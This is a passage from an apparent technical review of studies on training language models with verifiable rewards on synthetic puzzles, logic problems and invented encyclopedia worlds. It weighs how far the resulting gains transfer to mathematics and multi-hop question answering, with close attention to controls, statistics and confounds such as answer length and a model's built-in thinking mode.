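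To find out what the training had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues split each written answer into segments of roughly 80 to 250 tokens, at paragraph breaks and at words such as "suppose", "wait" and "alternatively". A small classifier labelled each segment as planning, setting up notation, listing cases, hypothesizing, computing, checking, backtracking, summarizing or other. They trained the classifier on 35,000 segments labelled by two DeepSeek models, which agreed with each other 86% of the time. The labels are good enough to compare averages over thousands of answers but less reliable for a single answer.

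The starting model's olympiad answers contained almost no checking, hypothesizing or backtracking. After puzzle SFT, the average answer had four checking steps and two hypothesizing steps, even though the model had seen such steps only in puzzle solutions. Ordinary RLVR then raised computing steps from 4.6 to 8.1 per answer and checking steps from 4.0 to 5.6, and joined them into longer chains. It also cut hypothesizing by about 70% and backtracking by 80%.

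| Average per OlymMATH-Hard answer | Starting model | After puzzle SFT | After ordinary RLVR | After RLVR with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesizing steps | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Backtracking steps | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Longest run of setting up, computing and checking | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward. Once a model usually picks the right approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives lengthens the answer without improving it, so training discourages the model from trying them. On the training puzzles, hypothesizing and backtracking fell by at least 95% as accuracy rose. The first approach is more likely to fail on an olympiad problem, and a model that no longer looks for a second one will then fail to solve it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) supports part of this account. On the number game Countdown,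 RLVR narrowed the model's choice of opening move but did not reduce its ability to complete other solutions once started.

The bonus brought backtracking back to its earlier level and hypothesizing to about 60% of it. One of the problems that only the bonus model solved shows how this could help. It asks for the minimum, over positive $x$, $y$ and $z$, of

$$\frac{(2+5y)(3x+z)(x+3y)(2z+5)}{xyz}.$$

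In one attempt, the ordinary RLVR model proved that the expression is at least 480, found that no values satisfy all the conditions for reaching 480, and answered 480 anyway. The bonus model first assumed that $x$, $y$ and $z$ were equal, which gave 784. It then dropped that assumption to look for a lower value and found the true minimum, $241 + 44\sqrt{30}$, or about 482.

The other published example is less convincing. The problem asks for the angle between two lines in a regular tetrahedron, and both models calculated a cosine of −7/18, which belongs to an obtuse angle. By convention the angle between two lines is the acute one, so the correct cosine is 7/18. The ordinary model gave the obtuse angle in 14 of its 32 attempts, much like the repeated wrong answers that Chen Yang found. In its successful attempt, the bonus model stated the convention, questioned it, and backtracked three times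 without finding a new method, recalculating the same number. It finally chose the acute angle on the false grounds that two edges of a regular tetrahedron meet at arccos(1/3), which it gave as 54.7°. The edges meet at 60°, and arccos(1/3) is about 70.5°.

Across all the problems, the link between recovery and success is weak. The bonus model solved 16 problems that the ordinary RLVR model did not, with 24 correct attempts out of 512. Only three of those 24 combined hypothesizing with backtracking, which Maniparambil and colleagues treat as the mark of recovery, so the combination can't account for most of the gain. It may well help when it occurs, since it was much rarer in failed attempts (8 out of 488). The number of these steps also doesn't track the scores across stages. The SFT model hypothesized more than three times as often as the ordinary RLVR model but solved fewer problems.

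Maniparambil and colleagues also report that the ordinary RLVR model's longest chains were longer in failed answers than in correct ones (14.5 steps against 10.0), and that with the bonus they were shorter in failed answers (8.3 against 10.3). These figures conflict with the overall averages of 6.6 and 4.1 in the table above, since an overall average must lie between the averages of its two parts. Until someone resolves the conflict, the comparison is poor evidence that the bonus directs effort to the right places.

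### Counting the problems gained and lost

The test has 100 problems, so each point in the steps of 7, 6 and 7 is one problem. The paper's appendix has enough detail to count the problems each model gained and lost. The last column below gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each problem that changed was equally likely to be gained or lost.

| Comparison | Newly solved | Lost | Net change | Change in headline score | Probability by chance |
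|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model to bonus model | 29 | 5 | +24 | +20 | under 0.01% |
| SFT model to bonus model | 24 | 9 | +15 | +13 | 1.4% |
| SFT model to ordinary RLVR model | 16 | 10 | +6 | +6 | 33% |
| Ordinary RLVR model to bonus model | 16 | 9 | +7 | +7 | 23% |

The full training programme clearly raised the score. There is fairly good evidence that RLVR with the bonus improved on SFT, but taken separately, neither the gain from ordinary RLVR nor the further gain from the bonus is distinguishable from chance.

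The counts in the first two rows don't match the headline scores. If the bonus model solved 36 problems and 29 of them were new, the starting model had solved seven of the 36. Adding the five that only the starting model solved gives it 12, not the 16 in the headline scores. By the same reasoning, the SFT model solved 21, not 23. Another table in the appendix lists no correct attempts for the starting model, although a pass@1 of 1.5% would mean about 48. The paper does not explain these differences. They don't cast doubt on the overall gain, but they leave its size uncertain by several problems.

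Much of the turnover is probably luck. The bonus model made 24 correct attempts on the 16 problems that only it solved, so it must have solved at least half of them exactly once. A model that solves a problem once in 32 attempts on average will fail all 32 attempts 36% of the time, so the ordinary model could be just as capable on many of these problems and still have failed them. Ordinary RLVR also appears to have lost 10 of the 23 problems that the SFT model solved. By comparison, the standard GRPO run in *Flat-RLVR* (2026) lost 6.3% of problems and gained 5.4%, with up to 256 attempts per problem.

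*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) shows how badly such counts can mislead. Yang compared 20 released RLVR models with their base models and examined 144 physics problems that only the RLVR model had solved, mostly in eight attempts each. New attempts and a reading of the solutions confirmed only 3.5% of these apparent gains. The puzzle study used 32 attempts, which produce fewer false gains than eight, so a larger share of its gains should be real. A second set of 32 attempts for every model would have measured that share.

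Maniparambil and colleagues saved each version of the model at several points during RLVR and reported the checkpoint with the best OlymMATH-Hard score. They also used that test in smaller pilot runs to choose the bonus over other methods. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true one, so this selection adds some further upward bias. The paper reports only one full-scale run of each version, so the variation between runs is unknown.

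### Puzzles or the teacher?

The best-supported gains come from the first stage, puzzle SFT, in which the model copied DeepSeek Reasoner. This stage accounts for about nine tenths of the total rise on AIME 2025, whether the model gets one attempt or 32. On the easier half of OlymMATH, it raised pass@32 from 33.9% to 72.0%, and the bonus model scored slightly lower, at 71.0%. RLVR appears to contribute more than half of the total rise only on OlymMATH-Hard.

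Training on a stronger model's solutions is known to extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics data, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning. Supervised training kept or widened the range of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. The rise after puzzle SFT therefore fits the existing evidence and does not contradict Yue and colleagues' view of RLVR.

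The teacher's solutions were all to puzzles, which is new. DeepSeek Reasoner is also strong at mathematics, and its puzzle solutions show general habits of checking and exploring alternatives. The smaller model evidently carried some of those habits over to mathematics. This is real transfer, but the habits came from the teacher, and the puzzles may have been only one of many ways to pass them on. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar pattern in a controlled experiment on chained algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill of chaining steps to longer problems, but only if the supervised examples had already introduced it.

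A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the answers got longer. Olympiad answers averaged 2.8 segments (a few hundred tokens) from the starting model and 19.6 (a few thousand tokens) from the SFT model. Few models could solve an olympiad problem in a few hundred tokens. But the SFT model did not simply write more of the same, since checking increased far more than length did, from about 0.1 steps per answer to 4.0. The bonus may also favour length, because a longer solution has more tokens from which to pick the 100 least likely.

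Two comparisons would help to separate these causes. One could prompt the starting model to write answers of several thousand tokens and measure pass@32 again. One could also train it on equally long DeepSeek Reasoner solutions to tasks that need little deduction, such as planning a trip or editing a text. If this training raised olympiad scores as much as the puzzles did, the gain would come from the teacher's way of writing, and the puzzles would have contributed little beyond answers that a program can check.

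## Logic of graded richness: what in the training data predicts the gain

The grid-puzzle model improved mainly by imitating a stronger model, so it remained unclear how much the puzzles themselves contributed. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning alone, with no teacher model. Its problem generator, ScaleLogic, varies the depth of the proof and the logical operators available while keeping the question format fixed. Separate copies of Qwen3-4B were trained on different versions of the problems. Training on the richest logic raised the model's average over eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49.39% to 60.05%, while the copies trained on the simplest versions levelled off near 52%.

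Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the kind of training data as well as the amount. But they had switched off Qwen3-4B's built-in mode for long reasoning, so training on richer logic might have taught the model something new or merely brought that reasoning back.

### Building a problem backwards

Each problem lists facts and rules, followed by four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows. The generator starts with a conclusion and works back to the facts. Suppose it needs a proof of depth 2 that Alice is zilup. (The made-up words prevent the model from using knowledge of the world.) It first writes a rule with that conclusion, "If Alice is morta, then Alice is zilup". To prove that Alice is morta, it adds "If Alice is quend, then Alice is morta". The proof now has depth 2, so the generator states the last premise, "Alice is quend", as a fact.

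The wrong options begin as equally complete proofs. For the option "Alice is dralk", the generator might write:

- Alice is fesho.
- If Alice is fesho, then Alice is wimbu.
- If Alice is wimbu, then Alice is dralk.

The generator then removes one of these lines at random. Without the middle line, a solver can still find a fact about Alice and a rule that ends in "dralk", but nothing connects them. Each new premise uses a word that appears in no other proof, so the conclusion can't be proved another way. In the logics with negation, the generator can instead negate a statement, so that the middle line ends "then Alice is not wimbu". Finally, it adds as many as five irrelevant rules and shuffles the lines. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with an automatic theorem prover, which confirmed all the answers.

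Each of the five logics includes the operators of the ones before it. For each logic, the table gives the best benchmark average, the gain from training on problems up to depth 12, and the exponent γ, which measures how quickly the amount of training needed rises with depth.

| Logic | Example of a rule | Best average | Gain at depth 12 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication only | If Alice is quend, then Alice is morta | 52.0% | +0.49 (depth 16) | 1.05 |
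| + conjunction | If Alice is quend and fesho, then Alice is morta | 52.0% | +2.04 | 1.67 |
| + negation | If Alice is quend, then Alice is not morta | 53.9% | +2.31 | 1.77 |
| + disjunction | If Alice is quend, then Alice is morta or wimbu | 56.2% | +4.90 | 2.11 |
| + quantification | If anyone is quend, then they are morta | 60.1% | +8.10 | 2.60 |

A rule that concludes "A or B" doesn't prove either one by itself, so the generator adds a fact that rules out one of them, or a rule that leads from the other to the same conclusion. With quantification, problems can involve two people, and a proof can apply the same general rule to each.

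### Results on the eight benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and in the required form, and 0 otherwise. Each model trained on problems of every depth up to its maximum until it solved 90% of held-out problems. The benchmark scores below are averages over eight answers per question.

| Test | Before | Implication only, depth 64 | Richest logic, depth 14 | Gain from richest logic |
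|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.9% | 86.2% | 91.5% | +7.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0% | 70.3% | 80.6% | +15.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.7% | 28.8% | 43.8% | +22.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 31.3% | +11.3 |
| Minerva | 40.2% | 41.3% | 43.7% | +3.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.3% | 55.1% | 64.4% | +11.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6% | 42.6% | 48.2% | +5.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and technology | 68.5% | 70.6% | 77.0% | +8.6 |

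The AIME and AMC tests have 100 questions between them but account for 57% of the rise in the average. Scores on the larger tests also rose, and the gain on OlympiadBench is at least four standard errors. Pass@8 on AIME 2024 rose from 40% to 67%, or from 12 problems to 20. On GPQA-Diamond, pass@8 fell from 76% to 72% even though the average score rose, so the gain there came from more reliable answers rather than a wider range of solvable questions.

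Small differences in score between the logics mean little. The six implication-only models differ only in training depth, yet they scored between 49.9% and 52.0%, and the depth-48 model did worse than the depth-24 model. The main results also come from one training run per configuration. A gain of 0.49 points therefore can't be distinguished from no gain, but noise of this size can't explain a gain of eight or ten points.

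### Equal depth and equal training

Richer logic takes longer to learn, so the models trained on it also received more training. Wang and colleagues made two comparisons to separate the effect of richer logic from that of more training.

The first comparison holds depth at 12, except for implication-only problems, which use depth 16 because the untrained model had nearly mastered the shallower ones. Gains rise with the richness of the logic, from 0.49 to 8.10 points (see the table of logics). But the implication-only model reached its target after 12 training steps, while the richest model would need about 280 by the law described below. So although the comparison controls for proof depth, the amount of training still differs more than twentyfold.

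The second comparison uses the model closest to 100 training steps in each logic. The gain was 2.32 points for implication only (depth 96, 80 steps), 2.38 with conjunction (depth 24, 95 steps), 4.90 with disjunction (depth 12, 102 steps) and 6.33 with quantification (depth 8, 98 steps). This is much better evidence that the kind of problem matters, since the model trained on the shallowest proofs gained the most. However, the amount of computation per training step varies, because longer answers contain more tokens to learn from.

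The number of candidate conclusions also predicts the gain. With the richest logic at depth 8, increasing that number from two to four raised the benchmark average from 52.5% to 55.7%, which doubled the gain. Going from four to six added only 0.6 points.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same model on 3-SAT problems of increasing size. In 3-SAT, the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The average gained 4.8 points, reaching 54.15% after 66 steps, and then stopped rising. This gain is close to the one from ScaleLogic's disjunction problems, which also combine "and", "or" and "not". The match fits the idea that the available operators matter, but a single comparison can't establish it.

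### The price of depth and where it runs out

Within each logic, the number of training steps $T$ needed to reach 90% accuracy followed a power law in the depth $D$:

$$T = a\,D^{\gamma}.$$

Doubling the depth multiplies the number of steps by $2^{\gamma}$, which is about 2 for the implication-only logic ($2^{1.05}$) and about 6 for the richest logic ($2^{2.60}$). The richest logic took 98 steps at depth 8, so the law predicts 98 × (14/8)^2.60, or about 420 steps, at depth 14. The actual number was 414.

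The extra steps come from the logic, not from longer or more complicated wording. When Wang and colleagues padded the implication-only rules with empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False", the exponent was 0.98, compared with 1.06 for the plain rules at the same depths. An implication-only problem at depth 96 fills about 3,000 tokens and took 80 steps to learn, while the richest problems at depth 8 average 744 tokens and took 98 steps.

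Starting with shallow problems and adding deeper ones as accuracy improved lowered the richest logic's exponent to 2.30. But counting steps understates the computation required, because both problems and answers get longer with depth. When computation is measured in arithmetic operations, the richest logic's exponent is 3.12, so doubling the depth multiplies the computation by almost nine.

The fit explains more than 99% of the variation in every logic, but for the richest logic it covers only depths up to 14. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some reason for caution about projecting it further. Its curves relate benchmark scores to training compute and fit about as well as Wang and colleagues' law, but their predictions were highly reliable only up to twice the compute used for the fit, and less so for coding and planning. Doubling the depth under ScaleLogic's richest logic would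 take well over twice the compute.

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on deeper proofs than any they had trained on, allowing answers up to four times the usual limit. Training on deeper proofs let a model solve deeper ones, but accuracy still fell to chance (25%) at about three times the training depth. Accumulated errors would cause a gentler decline. If each level of a proof carried the same small risk of error, a model that was right 90% of the time at depth 14 would still be right about 73% of the time at depth 42 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and one that started at 80% would be right about half the time. So the model had not learned a proof procedure that it could simply run for longer, which makes it less likely that it had learned a fully general method of reasoning.

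### Training without the right answers

Because random rewards alone can raise a Qwen model's math scores, Wang and colleagues ran random-reward and format-only controls on the richest logic at depth 8. They also trained a model with SFT on correct proofs found by a search program.

| Training | Held-out logic problems | Benchmark average | Length of answers to the logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
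| None | 34.4% | 49.4% | 1,700 tokens |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% | 5,600 tokens |
| Reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% | 900 tokens |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% | 1,200 tokens |
| SFT on proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% | – |

The gain therefore depended on information about which answers were correct, and neither formatting practice nor the drift from random rewards can explain it. This result is better controlled than any from the 2025 puzzle studies. The same pattern appeared on 500 zebra puzzles, where correct rewards raised the score from 64.7% to 75.1% and the other two rewards lowered it slightly.

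The SFT model learned the logic best but did worst on the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to narrow specialisation and forgetting. Some of the fall must be a failure to give readable answers, because the model scored 9.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option test where guessing would score about 25%. The proofs it copied also contained only the finished derivation. Wang and colleagues found that its correct answers to the logic problems contained 6.6 asserted steps on average, compared with 50.5 for the model trained with correct rewards. The grid-puzzle model had imitated long solutions full of checks and alternatives, and its olympiad scores rose. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model's mathematics improves when it practises writing out a search, and that knowing the rules of the puzzle is not enough.

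The longer answers of the model trained with correct rewards were mostly sound. A theorem prover confirmed 94.6% of the steps the model asserted, and in 89.4% of the answers the earlier steps were enough to prove the conclusion. The model was doing real deduction, even though the reward depended only on the final choice.

The table doesn't show whether the gain came from better logic or longer reasoning, because correct rewards were also the only ones that made answers longer. The controls would look the same whether the model had learned a new way of reasoning or resumed one it already had.

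### The thinking mode that was switched off

Qwen3 models can answer in two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of thought in a marked section before answering. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty thinking section, so the model answers directly. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained the 4B model to imitate larger Qwen3 models in both modes. Wang and colleagues used only non-thinking mode, but the report provides thinking-mode scores.

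| Test | Non-thinking, before logic training | Non-thinking, after the richest logic | Thinking mode, no logic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.9% | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 21.7% | 43.8% | 73.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6% | 48.2% | 55.9% |

On all four tests, switching on the thinking mode helps far more than 414 steps of logic training. The comparison somewhat favours the thinking mode, because Alibaba allowed up to 38,912 tokens on the AIME and 32,768 on the other tests, while Wang and colleagues stopped answers at 8,192. Even so, none of these gains exceeds what the untrained model could already do.

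Qwen3-4B's thinking and non-thinking modes were never fully separate. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check the non-thinking answers for reasoning, and it detected reasoning in 94% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark. On MATH-500, those answers averaged 969 tokens, compared with 4,750 in thinking mode. Training that rewards longer reasoning can therefore build on behavior already present in non-thinking mode.

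One of the ScaleLogic paper's examples shows what the change looks like. The problem asks for how many whole numbers $k$ from −500 to 500 the equation $\log(kx) = 2\log(x+2)$ has exactly one real solution. Removing the logarithms gives

$$x^2 + (4-k)x + 4 = 0,$$

which has a single root when $k$ is 0 or 8. The untrained model stopped there and answered 2 in all eight attempts. In its published solution, the trained model noticed that $k=0$ is not allowed, remarked that one value seemed too few, wrote "Wait", and looked for another case. For negative $k$, the equation has two negative roots whose product is 4, so exactly one of them lies between −2 and 0, where both logarithms exist. All 500 negative values therefore work, and with $k=8$ the answer is 501. The trained model got this right in seven of eight attempts.

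Wang and colleagues fairly describe this as a more systematic search through cases. Doubting an answer and trying again is also typical of Qwen3's thinking mode, so the example fits both explanations.

### A direct test on mathematics problems

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode brings back thinking mode. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The 4B model's AIME answers grew from 3,000 to 6,300 tokens. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, still well below the 74% it scored in thinking mode before training.

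Longer answers alone don't prove that the old mode had returned, so Zhu and colleagues tripled the change that training had made to the 8B model's weights. Accuracy rose to 72%, and half of the answers contained the marker that closes a thinking section, although none had opened one. The original model never wrote that marker in 1,260 non-thinking answers.

They also identified eight directions in each layer's activity that distinguish the two modes in the original model. While the trained model was answering, they reset its activity along those directions to the original model's values. This lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 24.4%, removing 75% of the gain. Resetting eight directions that capture the network's general variation removed 22%, and resetting eight random directions removed none. These shares are rough because they come from two answers to each of 90 problems, but the difference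 between 75% and 22% is probably real.

Pushing the original model's activity towards thinking mode, without any training, raised its accuracy from 19% to 60%. With a weaker push, it used words such as "wait" about as many times per answer as the trained model, but its accuracy was 29%, compared with the trained model's 43%. Training therefore did more than add these visible signs of reflection.

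Zhu and colleagues also suggest why correct rewards have this effect. Among answers to the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than the wrong ones did. One GRPO step on these answers moved the model towards thinking mode, and shuffling the advantages among the answers eliminated this shift. This would explain why only correct rewards lengthened the answers in ScaleLogic. However, Zhu and colleagues trained on mathematics, so their experiment shows that the mechanism exists in these models but does not measure how much it contributes to the gain from logic problems.

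### Why richer logic would still matter

If logic training mainly revives the thinking mode, the order of the five logics still needs an explanation. One possibility is that richer problems require more reasoning. With implication only, a solver can follow a chain from fact to conclusion, and greater depth only lengthens the chain. With "or" and general rules, the solver has to keep several possibilities open and rule some out. Short answers would then fail more often, so correct rewards would reinforce long ones more strongly. The benefit of extra candidate conclusions fits this account, since each one is another possibility to check.

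The number of tokens that the models generated during training partly supports this. With implication only, tokens and steps both grew with depth with an exponent of 1.05, so the average answer did not get longer as the problems got deeper. However, the two entries are identical down to the standard error, so one may be a copying mistake. In the richest logic, tokens grew faster than steps, with exponents of 2.97 and 2.60, so answers did get longer.

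The conjunction problems fit the length explanation less well. Their answers lengthened with depth about as fast as in the richest logic (2.06 for tokens, 1.67 for steps), yet the benchmark average never passed 52%. If these answers were still short in absolute terms, length could still explain the result. Otherwise, the kind of reasoning required must also matter, as Wang and colleagues believe. Comparing the five logics at equal answer length would help settle this.

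Replications leave the main question open. Training on the richest logic raised Qwen3-8B's average from 50.93% to 60.53%, so the gain is not limited to one model size, but that model has a thinking mode too. Wang and colleagues repeated part of the scaling experiment on Mistral AI's Ministral3-3B and found the same ordering of exponents, but they reported no benchmark results for it.

For now, it is more likely that most of the gain came from reviving reasoning the model already had, because its thinking mode could account for all of the gain and Zhu and colleagues traced a similar gain to that mode. If the logic-trained model, run with thinking mode on, beat the original model in the same mode and at the same output limit, the logic problems would have taught it something that the mode did not already contain.

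## Fictional people and real encyclopedia questions: separating format from skill

The ScaleLogic experiments tested transfer mainly on mathematics and science. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested it on questions about encyclopedia articles, which are much further from logic problems. They trained small models on invented families, arithmetic stories and truth-teller puzzles. The models became better at answering questions about real people and places, even though the training material contained no facts about the real world.

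The target questions are *multi-hop*, meaning they require facts from more than one document. One question in the MuSiQue benchmark, for example, is which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of *Valotte*. The model has to find in one document that the performer is Julian Lennon, and in another that McCartney wrote "Hey Jude" for him. Kabra and colleagues call the ability to join such facts *knowledge composition*, and they conclude that the models learned it from the generated problems. They also trained each model on answer format alone, a control that most of the 2025 puzzle studies lacked.

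### Four sources of training problems

| Source | What a problem asks | Difficulty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomWiki | Follow relations through articles about 25 invented people, for example to find the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend | 1 to 9 documents | F1 |
| GSM-Infinite | Solve a school-style word problem | 2 to 20 operations | Exact match |
| Family relationships | Say what one person in a family tree is to another | 3 to 20 people | Exact match |
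| Knights and knaves | Work out who lies | 2 to 6 people | Exact match |

The last two come from Reasoning Gym. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) originally designed *PhantomWiki* as a test whose answers no model could have memorised. Its program generates a new set of fictional people each time it runs, writes their articles from templates, and uses logic programming to find every correct answer.

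Kabra and colleagues trained each model with GRPO on 10,000 problems from a single source, using each problem once. They put everything the model needed in the prompt, including all 25 articles for a PhantomWiki question, and asked for the final answer between two tags. They then tested the models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, with the useful paragraphs mixed among irrelevant ones. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions take two hops, MuSiQue questions two to four, and SynthWorlds-RM questions two to six. CofCA's questions are rewritten so that memorised facts no longer help.

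The scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit. If $P$ (precision) is the share of the model's answer that is correct and $R$ (recall) is the share of the correct answer that the model gave, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

PhantomWiki questions can have several correct names, so F1 gives partial credit for an incomplete list. The real benchmarks usually compute F1 over the words in an answer. If the correct answer is "Julian Lennon" and a model answers "John Lennon", half of the model's words are correct and half of the correct words are present, so it scores 0.5.

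### Closer training, larger gains

Training on any of the four sources raised the small models' scores on all five benchmarks, and the smallest models gained most. After PhantomWiki training, Qwen3-0.6B improved by between 56% and 131%, depending on the benchmark, but its starting scores were low. On MuSiQue it started at 0.14, so a gain in that range means a final score between 0.22 and 0.32.

The same model started at 0.36 on HotpotQA, so even a 56% improvement would take it to about 0.56. Training on PhantomWiki, which closely resembles the target questions, therefore added at least 0.20. Training on GSM-Infinite's arithmetic problems took the model to 0.48, a gain of 0.12. The two gains differ by nearly three standard errors.

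Kabra and colleagues repeated the experiment with real questions, training separate models on 10,000 questions from each of the HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue training sets. These models outperformed the ones trained on PhantomWiki, and the gain on each benchmark was largest for the model trained on that benchmark's own questions. So the resemblance between training data and benchmark explains a good part of the results, from real questions down to arithmetic.

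Shared format doesn't explain all of the gains. An arithmetic story about the number of schools in a town has no articles to search and no real names, though the solver must still find one quantity and use it to find the next. Knights and knaves puzzles lack even that structure, and Kabra and colleagues report gains from them too. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that training on generated graph problems produced an average gain of 12.9% on real tasks that included multi-hop questions.

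Kabra and colleagues also trained two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started with much higher scores and gained less consistently. Memory limits forced the team to use eight and four attempts per problem instead of sixteen, and they trained each model only once per source. The weaker results could therefore come from the models' existing ability or from poorer training.

### What a reward for two tags can do

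For the format-only control, Kabra and colleagues trained the four small models for 3,000 steps with a reward of 1 for putting an answer between the required tags and 0 otherwise.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
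| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.27 → 0.26 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's HotpotQA score rose twentyfold even though the model received no information about which answers were correct. It could evidently answer many of the questions already but rarely put the answers where the grader checked for them. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that its gains from the generated problems come from both better formatting and better answers.

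For Qwen3-0.6B, by contrast, all three changes are about one standard error or less, so learning to use the tags cannot explain the model's HotpotQA gains of at least 0.20 after PhantomWiki training or 0.12 after arithmetic training.

Kabra and colleagues make the same claim about Qwen3-1.7B, but the evidence is weaker. Format training alone raised its HotpotQA score by about 0.05, and GSM-Infinite training raised it by 0.07, to 0.67. The difference between these gains is about one standard error. Most of the apparent transfer from GSM-Infinite in this model could be formatting.

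Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, already used the right format before training, according to Kabra and colleagues. If every attempt had earned the format reward, GRPO would have left the model unchanged. But its score on 2WikiMultihopQA fell by 0.18, more than six standard errors, so some attempts must have lacked the tags. One possible reason is the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Phi writes long chains of thought, and an answer that reaches the limit ends before the tags, so the format reward would favour shorter reasoning. That could hurt accuracy, but it does not explain why the other two scores barely moved.

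Some of the transfer in the Qwen3 and Phi models could come from learning to answer briefly, although Kabra and colleagues conclude that all of it must come from learning to compose knowledge. The format reward checks only for the tags, so a model that writes "The performer is Julian Lennon" between them earns the full reward. On HotpotQA, the usual scoring drops the word "the" and counts two of the remaining four words as correct, for an F1 of 0.67, while the bare name would score 1. PhantomWiki and GSM-Infinite give full marks only for bare names, attributes or numbers, so training on them also teaches brevity, which the control leaves out.

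Rescoring the saved outputs with a program that accepts the right name anywhere between the tags would show how much of the gain came from shorter answers. Knights and knaves answers need a clause about every character, so brevity is a poor explanation for the gains from training on those puzzles. The study has no random-reward run, but Phi, which is not a Qwen model, also improved after training on the generated problems.

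### Imitating the arithmetic solutions

GSM-Infinite supplies a worked solution to each problem, which allowed Kabra and colleagues to compare supervised fine-tuning with RLVR on the same training problems.

| Model and test | Before | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM-Infinite accuracy | 2.4% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA F1 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM-Infinite accuracy | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
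| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA F1 | 0.594 | 0.576 | 0.666 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved the smaller model's arithmetic more than RLVR did, but the gains transferred much less. Neither change in HotpotQA after SFT reaches two standard errors. Success on the training task is therefore a poor guide to transfer, as it was for the ScaleLogic model that imitated finished proofs.

The worked solutions help explain the result. A program writes them in a terse notation, with lines such as "Define adult wolf in Maple Creek as r; so r = 2." SFT trains the model to reproduce that notation, which is of little use for an article about a musician, whereas RLVR lets the model keep its own way of writing. The experiment is good evidence against imitating these solutions, but much weaker evidence about SFT on solutions in ordinary prose, which Kabra and colleagues did not test.

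Giving shorter answers may do little by itself to raise HotpotQA scores. The SFT model solves 77% of the arithmetic problems, so it must be putting a bare number between the tags, yet its HotpotQA score hardly changed. Brevity may still have helped if SFT also made the model worse at reading and the two effects cancelled out.

### Have the models learned to compose?

Kabra and colleagues also tested the trained models on PhantomWiki worlds and GSM-Infinite problems that share no facts with the training data. Scores rose steadily during training at every level of difficulty, including on reasoning chains longer than any in the training set. The models had therefore not just memorised the invented people in the training data, or just recalled facts from pretraining, since the facts in the test questions were invented.

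However, these are new and harder instances of familiar tasks, which are the two nearest kinds of transfer test. Ruling out recalled facts doesn't rule out an existing skill. Qwen3 had already been trained on a large amount of generated reasoning data, and it may have been able to chain facts, but unreliably. Measuring pass@k with many samples would help settle this.

The second kind of evidence comes from intermediate steps. MuSiQue and CofCA include sub-questions with answers, so Kabra and colleagues could check whether a model's reasoning mentioned those answers. In the *Valotte* question, they would look for "Julian Lennon" as a step toward the final answer, "Hey Jude". As Qwen3-0.6B trained on PhantomWiki or GSM-Infinite, its reasoning contained more of the correct intermediate answers, even though the reward depended only on the final one. This would be expected if the model were getting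 better at composition.

Longer or more thorough quotation would also produce this pattern, because a model that copies more of the documents into its reasoning will mention more of the right names, whether or not it uses them. A stricter test would count an intermediate answer only when the next step depends on it, and would compare reasoning of equal length.

A gain on these benchmarks could also come from better use of long prompts. PhantomWiki gives the model 25 articles, most of them irrelevant to the question, and the real benchmarks similarly supply mostly irrelevant paragraphs. Training might have taught the model to find the right passage, to keep its attention on the documents, or to rely on them more than its memory. Each of these would help even on a question that needed only one document.

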